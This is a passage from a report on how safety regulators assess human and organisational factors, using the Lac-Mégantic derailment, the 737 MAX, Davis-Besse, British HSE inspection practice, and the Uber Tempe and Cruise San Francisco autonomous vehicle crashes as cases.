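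Adding more elements may not help either. Thomas, quoted by Darby, warned that an ever-longer list of components could dilute effort and take time from the ones that matter. This is a problem for the broader framework that Wichner and colleagues propose, which has five main elements and more than twenty subdivisions. They answer that the framework would be voluntary, and that companies could use it as a menu for problems they have already found. However, a company with the biases described earlier may not have found its problems, and would probably choose the items it already understands.

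Critics and defenders of the SMS agree more than their language suggests, since both want a company to notice problems and act on them, and neither defends a form for its own sake. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company does this. The model in HSE's *Development of a working model*, meant partly to help inspectors unfamiliar with human factors, fitted less well when inspections dealt with senior management, because it was difficult to link managers' actions to particular risk controls. Tracing a single entry may be more practical than judging the whole system. At the shuttle company, an auditor could start with the claim that drivers catch 99 per cent of failures, ask who last checked that figure, and then ask to see the current roster.

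## What regulators in other industries did about the missing expertise

Auditors ask to see driver rosters only if they have learned, from a course or from experience, that rosters affect safety. Regulators in several industries took on work that required this kind of knowledge before many of their staff had it. Some discovered what they lacked only after an accident.

### Canadian railways

Until 2001 Transport Canada supervised railways mainly by inspecting track, rolling stock and crews at work. New regulations that year required every federal railway to run a safety management system, and the department also had to audit these systems. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* explains that an inspector looks for what is wrong, while an auditor looks for the reasons why. A review panel warned in 2007 that the two jobs need distinctly different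 skills. The panel also thought the department was treating a railway as compliant once the required processes existed.

The Board was investigating the derailment of a runaway oil train in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The driver had parked the train for the night at Nantes, and early on 6 July 2013 it rolled about seven miles into the town. The fires and explosions killed 47 people. The railway, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA), had been running such trains with a crew of one.

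Transport Canada's inspectors had seen several warning signs at MMA. A notice they issued in 2009 mentioned badly secured cars at Nantes in 2005. In 2011 they found 26 cars in another yard without proper hand brakes, and in 2012 they noted a crew that had left its equipment without testing whether the brakes would hold. An audit might have explained why such faults kept recurring. MMA's supervisors had carried out 3,789 checks on staff in four years, but since 2009 they had never checked whether a Canadian employee performed that brake test.

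In the 12 years after the regulations took effect, the department's Quebec office completed only three audits of whether a railway's safety processes worked. The office was responsible for four regional railways. Each audit covered only part of an SMS, and two of the three were at MMA.

When MMA proposed one-person crews in 2009, Transport Canada recognised that it lacked the tools to review the railway's risk assessment and commissioned research. MMA's revised assessment listed 16 risks but none from one person doing work that two had shared, such as securing a train at the end of a shift. Officials in Quebec had worried for years about the railway's suitability, and the department had raised fatigue and the lack of consultation with employees as early as 2009. But no rule prevented one-person crews, and in 2012 the department told MMA it only had to comply with existing rules. Officials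 finished their own guideline for reviewing such proposals in March 2013, four months before the accident.

These officials noticed the human and organisational problem, but they had no method for assessing it and doubted that they could act on it. Most of the Quebec inspectors had attended a course on auditing, yet some still felt unprepared, particularly to lead an audit. Many thought they could do little if a railway ignored its own SMS. They had some reason to think so, because the department's policy was not to prosecute railways for deficiencies in an SMS they had implemented, although the minister could order corrections in serious cases.

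The Auditor General of Canada examined the whole programme before the accident and reported later in 2013. *Oversight of Rail Safety*, by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, reports that the department had calculated in 2009 that it needed 20 auditors to cover 31 railways every three years. The Auditor General found 10 qualified people, who had completed or nearly completed 14 audits in three years, about a quarter of the department's own minimum. The deputy minister told the committee that the cause was poor staff management, not a lack of money.

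Transport Canada gave a more favourable account of its training. Its head of rail safety said, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that about 77 per cent of inspectors had taken the proper courses and that almost all would have by June 2014. The figures may measure different things, because taking a course does not make someone able to lead an audit, as the Quebec inspectors had said of themselves.

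The Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (2021) found progress. The department had audited every railway at least once in four years, and in 61 of 66 sampled inspections it had confirmed that companies fixed the faults. But its auditors still checked only whether an SMS met the regulations, not whether it made the railway safer, and they had used the standard checklist in only six of 24 audits. In 2019–20 the department's 149 rail safety staff completed 40,530 inspections and 19 SMS audits, or more than 2,000 inspections for every audit. This ratio exaggerates the difference in effort because an audit is a much bigger job. One audit had found that a railway had nothing to show that its employees had the skills for their work, but planners did not use such findings to decide where to send inspectors.

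Since April 2022 the department has checked effectiveness in all its SMS audits. The Railway Association of Canada complained in February 2026 that the audits still focus on administrative issues and that railways learn little about safety from them. The association has an interest in fewer audits, but its complaint resembles that of critics who see an SMS as paperwork. In March 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which had asked for proper audits in 2014, downgraded its rating of the department's response to "Unsatisfactory" (*TSB Recommendation R14-05*). The Board was still finding ineffective safety management systems in its investigations.

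### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had far more experience certifying aircraft than Transport Canada had auditing an SMS, but it still had difficulty with an assumption about pilots when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The company assumed in its hazard assessments that if the software did this at the wrong moment, the crew would recognise the problem and correct it in time. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed the assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

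The crews had not responded as Boeing assumed they would. Besides the faulty system, they had unreliable speed and altitude readings, which set off other alerts, and the Ethiopian crew would also have heard a loud recorded warning not to sink. The NTSB's director of aviation safety, Dana Schulze, said this combination "never got evaluated in the simulator", HeraldNet reported. Schulze added that years of research had shown that pilots may not respond as designers intend when several alarms go off at once. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to allow for multiple alerts.

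The FAA could see that the safety assessment included a pilot's response, but could not tell from the paperwork whether an ordinary crew would respond that way. The shuttle company's claim that drivers catch 99 per cent of failures has the same weakness, which an engineer could miss while checking the arithmetic in either case.

The FAA commissioned an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported in October 2019. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) recommended that the FAA expand its human factors resources for certification. Bellamy (2019) reported the team's observation that test pilots react differently to a malfunction than airline pilots who are not expecting one. A manufacturer that tries out a failure on its own test pilots may therefore get a reassuring result that is a poor guide to how a tired crew would react on a routine flight.

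The review also found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design, with "inadequate awareness" of the software, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. That finding was about specialists in general. It also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who had FAA authority to approve design changes. A human factors specialist could have done little about MCAS without knowing how it worked, or if a manager could pressure the person signing the approval.

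### American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deliberately gave up much of its work making broad judgements about how well companies ran their plants. Its staff used to grade each plant periodically on several areas of performance, but owners complained that the grades were subjective. In 1998 the commission suspended the grading and decided against developing a systematic way to assess plant managers. In 2000 it replaced the grades with a programme that relied on numerical indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, and on the seriousness of individual inspection findings.

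In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant. The leak had left visible deposits for years, and the owner had put off work that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. The plant's indicators had shown little sign of trouble. In its own investigation, the owner concluded that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator.

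The commission revised its inspections in 2006 rather than going back to grading managers. When inspectors find a significant fault, they now also consider whether an organisational weakness contributed to it, such as poor decision-making or a failure to follow up known problems. If the same weakness keeps appearing, the commission can ask the company to have its safety culture assessed. Judgements about culture are now based on valves or procedures that inspectors have examined, so it is harder for the company to dismiss them as impressions. The drawback is that inspectors have to find several faults before anyone looks at what connects them.

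### Specialist inspectors in Britain

HSE set up its human factors team for hazardous sites in 1999. Anderson described the team as a mix of experienced field inspectors, psychologists and ergonomists, who study how to fit work to the people doing it. Its visits usually lasted one to five days. Moon reported in *HF in the Health and Safety Executive* that HSE later had separate onshore and offshore teams, and that the onshore team spent about 90 per cent of its time on planned inspections and 10 per cent on incidents.

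Anderson wrote that many companies' safety reports read as if nobody worked at the site. Others mentioned people but gave a figure with no justification, such as a 0.0001 probability that an operator would fail to respond to an alarm. HSE staff called this the "magic number" approach. For comparison, Moon's presentation gives typical failure rates, including a nine in ten chance of failing to act correctly within the first minute of an emergency. This is 9,000 times the alarm figure, but the two do not contradict each other because a routine alarm is not an emergency. A company that quotes either figure needs to explain which conditions it applies to.

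The governing principle in *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments* (2016) is that a company that relies on people to prevent a major accident should treat human factors "with the same rigour as technical and engineering measures". The COMAH Competent Authority produced the guide for the inspectors from HSE and its partner agencies who enforce Britain's major accident rules.

Rigour here means a method that an inspector can check. The company first identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause or worsen a major accident. Someone competent in the method then goes through each task on site with the people who do it. Together they work out how each step could go wrong and what would make that more likely, such as poor lighting, time pressure or a missing tool. The company should look for changes to the equipment or the process before it relies on procedures and training. The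 work must also cover maintenance, and a company that leaves it out is unlikely to get a good score.

If the shuttle company did this for refitting a sensor bracket, the night technicians would be in the room and would probably mention that there are now two of them.

The guide divides the subject into six topics and says who should normally inspect each. Specialists inspect the design of plant and controls at all sites, and the analysis of human performance at most sites in the higher hazard category. General inspectors handle much of the rest, including procedures, competence and permits to work. They can also inspect simple sites, such as warehouses where whisky matures, without a specialist. But the guide strongly advises them to call one for small chemical plants where workers control reactions by hand, because these look simple but are especially vulnerable to human failure. A small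 shuttle service with one safety driver per vehicle resembles such a plant in some ways.

General inspectors score what they find and should consider returning with a specialist if the score is 40 or worse. HSE also gives them a toolkit of questions on subjects such as human factors in accident investigations and the usability of procedures.

It is harder to say whether all this has prevented accidents. After about three years, Anderson reported that some companies had rewritten their safety reports and appointed someone to champion human factors, and that one site had shortened its start-up times after the team's visit. These are the team's observations of its own work, and Anderson also found that many of the most hazardous sites still had considerable weaknesses.

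The regulators' later use of incident data is a more convincing sign of expertise, because they checked their assumptions about people against evidence and changed their minds. In 2011 HSE made staff competence a priority for the chemical industry, and inspectors worked on it from 2012 to 2015. An analysis of incidents up to 2014 then found that many other causes, including poor procedures, poor plant design and bad communication at shift handover, were more common than failings in competence management. The regulators widened their inspections in response. The analysis covered only incidents that began with human or management failures, so it can't show what share of all accidents such failures cause.

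British inspectors did all this under general legal requirements. Human Reliability's *Human Factors in Major Accident Hazard Regulation and Guidance* points out that the European directive behind the British rules does not mention human factors explicitly. The directive requires a safety management system (SMS) that covers organisation, training and management of change, and lets each country decide what inspectors look for. Regulators of autonomous vehicles may have similar room to interpret general SMS requirements.

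Nuclear regulators examine senior managers more directly. The IAEA issued requirements on leadership and management for safety in 2016, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses leadership, organisational capability, decision-making and learning. Its reviewers ask executives, for example, who will replace experts when they retire. They also interview a cross-section of staff and compare the written system with how people do the work. Staff interviews matter because senior managers commonly rate their company's safety culture more highly than the workforce does.

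### Where to keep the expertise

A regulator that wants organisational and human factors expertise can hire specialists, train its existing inspectors, or buy outside advice. Each option has a typical way of going wrong.

A specialist team is small, so someone has to decide which sites it visits. In its early years, HSE's team usually visited a site at the local inspector's request, so an inspector who did not recognise a human factors problem would not have called the team in. As an example with invented numbers, if 100 sites have such a problem, general inspectors recognise it at 30 of them, and specialists confirm it at nine out of ten of the sites they visit, the regulator finds 27 problems. Making the specialists infallible would raise the total to 30, while teaching the general inspectors to recognise the problem at 60 sites would raise it to 54.

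Under the British guide, specialists cover certain sites and topics whether or not anyone has asked them to, which partly solves this problem. That works as long as there are enough specialists. Having a specialist team can also encourage everyone else to think that human and organisational factors are now the team's job, as happens inside companies.

Training all inspectors avoids the problem of referral but tends to produce thin knowledge. Transport Canada's later course spent one day on safety management systems and three on auditing. That is enough time to teach an inspector to ask for the roster, but hardly enough to teach them to judge whether it leaves drivers too tired, or to argue the point with a company that has hired its own fatigue expert. An inspector who conducts dozens of inspections for every audit will also get little practice at auditing. Transport Canada's more recent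 audits of effectiveness include inspectors who know railway operations, which is sensible because an auditor who knows only management systems may not realise which job on a train is the dangerous one.

In principle, outside consultants can supply deep knowledge quickly. But Transport Canada wanted the research it commissioned on one-person crews by October 2009, and the National Research Council, a federal research body, didn't finish it until March 2012. The researchers gave good advice, concluding that cutting a crew to one person without suitable changes to operations and technology reduces safety, and that the effect depends on the task. When MMA extended its one-person trains to the line west of Lac-Mégantic four months after the research was finished, the department had still not turned the advice into a guideline for its staff.

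Consultants also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Anderson saw this at chemical companies, where expertise too often stayed outside the firm. The British guide accepts consultants if the company remains an "intelligent customer", meaning someone there knows enough to ask for the right work and judge the result. The same condition should apply to a regulator. An agency with no specialist on its own staff cannot tell a good report on safety drivers from a bad one, and would probably choose the cheaper one.

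The British arrangement combines the first two options. It has a few specialists and many general inspectors who know when to call them, and fixed rules set out when they must. If a regulator oversees very few autonomous vehicle companies, even one or two specialists could visit them all. It would need referral rules later, as the number of fleets grows.

### The case for leaving culture alone

Some people who accept that culture affects safety still think regulators should enforce rules and leave culture alone. A regulator can order the shuttle company to put four technicians on the night shift, but it can't order them to trust their supervisor. If the company's licence depended on showing a good culture, its staff would soon learn what to tell the inspector, and honest answers would become harder to get.

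Judging a company's culture could also be unfair. Two inspectors could visit the same workshop and disagree about its culture, and a company that lost its licence over such a judgement would have good grounds for complaint. Better instruments might not remove the problem. In *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*, French and Steel (2017) drew on their experience as British rail accident investigators and listed weaknesses in every kind of evidence about a safety management system. They noted doubts about the reliability, validity and response rates of culture questionnaires. They cited a researcher who surveyed offshore workers before and after an accident and found that the first survey had missed safety problems that came to light later. They also cited the argument that asking how people feel about safety shifts the blame onto the workforce, because it implies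 that better attitudes would have prevented the accident.

Regulators also have some reason not to intrude on management, because a safety management system (SMS) is supposed to leave responsibility with the company. An inspector who tells a company how to lead its staff, or whom to put in charge, is starting to run the company. If an accident follows, the managers can say that they did what the regulator wanted.

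These are good reasons for caution, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's retreat in 1998 shows that regulators take them seriously. But keeping to the rules only works if they cover what matters. The rules at MMA did not, because they allowed one person to secure an oil train at night.

A defender of rules could argue that Canada needed a better rule, and the experience of another Canadian railway partly supports this. Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway introduced one-person crews in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. Officials, managers, employees, and industry and union representatives then worked out together how to run such trains safely, and the railway resumed one-person operation in 1997 under 69 conditions. Drivers and traffic controllers had to have 120 to 130 hours of training, and trains on the main track needed devices to detect other vehicles nearby. MMA considered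 the 69 conditions unattainable. It planned about four hours of training, and some of its drivers, including the one who parked the train at Nantes, got a short briefing in a manager's office.

An inspector can tell 120 hours of training from a briefing without judging MMA's culture. But somebody had to know that the conditions should cover training and the missing crew member's tasks, so writing good rules about people takes the same expertise as judging them well. American researchers had found that conductors not only help with physical work but also plan and solve problems with drivers.

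### Conditions an inspector can check

Much of what people call culture consists of conditions that an inspector can examine directly. Moon describes a locomotive that exploded in a tunnel on an underground railway construction project, killing the two people on board. It may have been exceeding the 30 km/h limit. A human factors analysis of why drivers sped found that heavily loaded locomotives tended to jump out of gear on the slopes, that nobody told drivers how much their loads weighed, and that faults they reported went unrepaired. Drivers also believed that the limit was there to protect pedestrians, who were not allowed in that part of the tunnel, and the radar speed checks did not cover that part. An inspector could have verified nearly all of this before the accident from load records, the fault book and a walk through the tunnel.

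A second case from the same presentation shows why the inspector still needs training. A swimmer drowned in clear view of a lifeguard. Five lifeguards were on shift and changed position about every 20 minutes, so a check of staffing and breaks would have found little wrong. The investigator measured the camera images that the lifeguard was supposed to watch. They were about nine centimetres wide, tinted blue and partly hidden behind a bar. The swimmer, a competent regular, sank gradually, without any sudden movement to attract attention. Moon concluded that people are bad at spotting rare events that hardly stand out from their surroundings, and the pool's owner installed a system to detect drowning. A safety driver who spends months watching a shuttle stop when it should has a rather similar task.

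For the shuttle company, an inspector could separate the two kinds of question like this:

| Subject | What the inspector can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | How many technicians worked each night, compared with the number in the risk assessment | Whether that number is enough |
| Workload | How often the amber light comes on in a shift, and how long drivers go without a break | How many false warnings a driver can sit through and still react to a real one |
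| Authority to stop work | Who took a shuttle out of service in the past year, how long it took, and how managers responded | Whether technicians believe they could do the same |

The middle column addresses most of the objection about subjectivity, because two inspectors should get the same result and a company can challenge that result with its own records. It also limits intrusion, since the regulator can insist that somebody on the night shift has the power to withdraw a shuttle while leaving the company to choose who.

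French and Steel warn that maintenance records are often incomplete or inaccurate, and that a completed entry does not prove that anyone did the work. They rate interviews with working-level staff among the best sources on what caused an accident, although a person's relationship with their manager affects what they say. An inspector would therefore want both records and interviews. If the log shows that nobody has withdrawn a shuttle all year, the inspector could ask the technicians whether nothing had gone wrong or staff were afraid to withdraw one.

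Their answers belong mostly to the right-hand column, and a regulator can use them without treating them as grounds for punishment. If three technicians say that nobody acts on their warnings, the inspector can check what happened to each of the last 20. Any order would then rest on the unanswered warnings. The British guide is also cautious. It has inspectors examine how a company manages organisational factors but does not have them score it formally, on the grounds that these inspections are one-off exercises.

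Inspectors will still need some judgement. A structural engineer likewise relies on experience to decide how much corrosion is acceptable, and companies accept the decision because the engineer can explain the reasons and another engineer can check them. An inspector who concludes that two technicians cannot do the work of four should have to meet the same standard, by showing how many jobs there are, how long each takes and how many are unfinished by morning.

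## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

In March 2018 Uber was testing autonomous vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, with one safety driver in each car. Arizona did not review such tests if a person was on board, so no inspector asked Uber to show that one driver was enough. Five years later a driverless vehicle run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Both crashes have a convincing technical explanation, but a regulator who considered only that would have missed much about the organisational and human factors involved.

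### Tempe: the last six seconds

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road when an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed her. The car's data appear in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified her | What the ADS predicted or did |
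|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her about 350 feet ahead; no conflict predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
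| 1.2 | Bicycle | Registered an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the pause, sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore registered her as a series of objects that were stationary or moving parallel to the car.

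Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would take harder braking than a set limit, and it gave the ADS time to rule out a false alarm and the driver time to take over. The driver got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the ADS would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

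A rough calculation suggests that the pause mattered less than the ADS's earlier failure to recognise the danger. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking from that moment would have reduced the speed at impact only to about 35 mph. The hardest braking that the road's grip allowed would have stopped the car in about 21 metres if it had taken effect instantly, but real brakes take a moment to act. The ADS needed to recognise the danger two or three seconds sooner.

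Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British track test with a dummy also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed. By December 2018 Uber and Volvo had resolved the conflict by making the two systems work together.

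A regulator who read the crash as a technical failure would require an ADS to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only make an impact less severe. It would also require a company to leave the manufacturer's emergency braking on unless the replacement is at least as good. These are sensible rules, and a test track could check most of them. Uber made all these changes and found in simulation that the newer software would have avoided Herzberg. But an ADS still in development will have other faults that nobody has found, which is why the car had a safety driver.

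### Tempe: the company that ran the test

The driver's phone was streaming a television show. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

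Uber banned its drivers from using phones at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking this rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Managers knew before the crash that some drivers used their phones, but supervisors usually watched the videos of drivers only after someone had reported a possible offence. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked the videos of the driver in the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands, and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

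Until that autumn, a second person in the passenger seat had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet simple enough for the driver to use and merged the two jobs, which let it put more test cars on the road. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the second person had also been a backup observer and a reminder to the driver to pay attention. The driver now had to record events as well, which sometimes required looking away from the road.

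Before Uber removed the second person from its test cars, a management of change procedure should have required someone to list everything that person did. Uber's testing unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The manager responsible for keeping the cars running was therefore also the one who would have had to object to running them with fewer people.

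Uber's software made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although people elsewhere in the company knew to expect them. Uber trained its drivers to expect such pedestrians, using motorised dummies for practice. Drivers met them routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber's accident record gave little warning of the 2018 crash. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and in only two had the Uber car hit something. A regulator who counted collisions caused by the automated driving system would have found the numbers reassuring. Twenty-five of the 37 were rear-end crashes, which might have led a regulator to ask whether the cars were braking unexpectedly, although the NTSB did not conclude that they were.

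The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

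The evidence for a poor safety culture varies in strength. The unwatched videos and the removal of the second person are directly relevant to the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber for putting its phone rule in a general booklet instead of a separate document for drivers to sign, but this driver knew the rule. Uber had never given her the drug tests its policy required, but impairment played no part in her driving, so this failure shows only that Uber treated its rules casually.

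Arizona applied only ordinary traffic law to tests with a person on board. It suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. However, it had not changed its requirements by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, so another company could have tested in the same way. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

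The NTSB based its recommendations on the organisational explanation. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It also wanted Arizona to require a plan for managing drivers' inattention and to have "a task group of experts" review it. The recommendation did not specify the kind of experts, so a panel of software engineers would satisfy it. Pennsylvania adopted a condition that is easier to check. To test above 25 mph there, a company needs either a second person in the front seat or a driver with enhanced training.

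### Macrae's five sources of risk

"Inadequate safety culture" covers several different problems at Uber. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) separates them using a five-domain framework, developed by analysing 48 public documents, including NTSB material, Uber's own safety reviews and investigative journalism.

| Domain | Where the risk comes from | An example at Uber | Main evidence |
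|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of a system depend on one another | Misclassification prevented early avoidance, and the pause and braking limits then prevented a late response | NTSB |
| Organisational | Roles, supervision and management | Nobody had the dedicated job of managing the safety of test drives | NTSB and Uber's external review |
| Technological | The capabilities and limits of the equipment | The car relied on an experimental ADS while its standard emergency braking was off | NTSB |
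| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Several near misses waited days for review because the fleet had outgrown the staff who analysed them | Press reports |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Leaders focused on the number of autonomous miles driven, which reportedly encouraged the move to one driver | Press reports and a later statement by Uber |

The framework is useful because a technical decision can have an organisational origin. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the pause because it was concerned about false alarms. Macrae draws on press reports that connect the limits on emergency braking with a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. The reports also say that the unit's leaders wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive on a test drive. Both accounts could be true, since passengers dislike needless braking. An inspector who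 examined only the code would find the limits but not learn that a comfort target might have influenced them.

Macrae describes the framework as provisional, and it rests on a single crash. The examples of cultural and epistemic risk rely heavily on journalists' sources, who may have had grievances. The domains also overlap. The move to one driver, for instance, illustrates organisational, epistemic and cultural risk. A regulator could hardly use the framework to score companies, but it does suggest asking whether a company can analyse surprising events as fast as its fleet produces them. The NTSB's recommendations left this question out, and an inspector could answer it from the dates in the incident log.

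### How much blame belongs to the driver

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish's main examples are the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors.

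Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, when little else is known. The accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did not create one. In the 1980s a software error caused the machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it.

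Within days of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

But she had more control than the people in Elish's main examples, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. The show had been streaming since before the car reached a public road, so this was a violation in Anderson's sense rather than a momentary lapse. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which seems too mild for a choice she made before setting off. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, linked that choice to the 73 earlier successful trips, which probably made it feel safe to her but did not make it acceptable.

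The driver determined whether one car had an attentive supervisor that evening, but Uber's choices affected how often drivers across its whole fleet were inattentive. Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe alone, had already caught 18 of its drivers using phones, and rarely checked the videos. Some of its drivers were almost certain to be looking at a phone on any given night, and dismissing this driver would have done little to change that.

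The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and most of its 19 findings concern Uber or the authorities. The wording of the probable cause still matters because many people will read nothing else. Someone who read only that sentence would respond by banning drivers from using phones, but Uber had already done that. The driver deserved serious blame, but the NTSB presented the company's failures as contributing factors, which put too much emphasis on her role for the purpose of preventing another crash.

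*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) separates role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a post, from moral and legal responsibility, so that responsibility can be discussed without starting from blame. The paper compares the NTSB's findings with a bow-tie, a common diagram that shows a hazard's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The diagram would have left out several of the roles and causes that mattered in Tempe. The paper proposes that a safety case should name the roles explicitly. An entry stating that the driver monitors the road would then need another naming who checks that the driver does so. This change would also improve the shuttle company's hazard entry.

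### San Francisco: the car that drove on

On 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle in the next lane. The Cruise vehicle hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then made what Cruise called a pullover manoeuvre and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

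Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the ADS had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately until they collided. The ADS then failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the Cruise vehicle had hit her and misjudged the vehicle's position. Carrier Management (2024) reported that these errors led the vehicle to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

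Pulling over after a minor bump is reasonable because it clears the lane, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the vehicle, and the Cruise car had no driver on board who could get out and look. A regulator who saw only a technical failure would therefore require the vehicle to stay stopped after hitting a person, or after any impact it cannot identify, until a human confirms it is safe to move, and would also require tests with a dummy under the vehicle. The crash led to a safety recall.

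Outsiders can learn little more about how the errors arose. The law and technology centre Stanford CIS (2024) noted that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants.

Someone at Cruise wrote or approved the rule that a vehicle should pull over after certain collisions, and it would help to know whether anyone had asked what would happen if a person were trapped. The main public investigation, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise and General Motors, did not look into this organisational question. It examined only what Cruise told regulators, officials and the media, and left safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission.

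### San Francisco: what Cruise told regulators

News of the dragging spread quickly inside Cruise. Quinn Emanuel lists a meeting at 12:15 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer's message at 3:45 a.m., and meetings of the crisis team and senior leaders from 6:00 a.m. Before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, including some of those who gave the briefings.

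Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in those meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident, let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. The DMV said that it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement.

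Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with the city's transport, police and fire departments. However, the firm worked for Cruise and its owner, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish conclusively which video the DMV saw. Cruise showed journalists a version that stopped just before its vehicle hit the woman. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a fine of $500,000. The admission makes it hard to blame the failure to disclose on a bad internet connection alone.

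Quinn Emanuel blamed the omission largely on a "myopic focus" on the media. Cruise's leaders were intent on correcting early coverage that wrongly suggested their vehicle had caused the first collision. They stressed the Nissan's role and said much less about what the Cruise vehicle did next.

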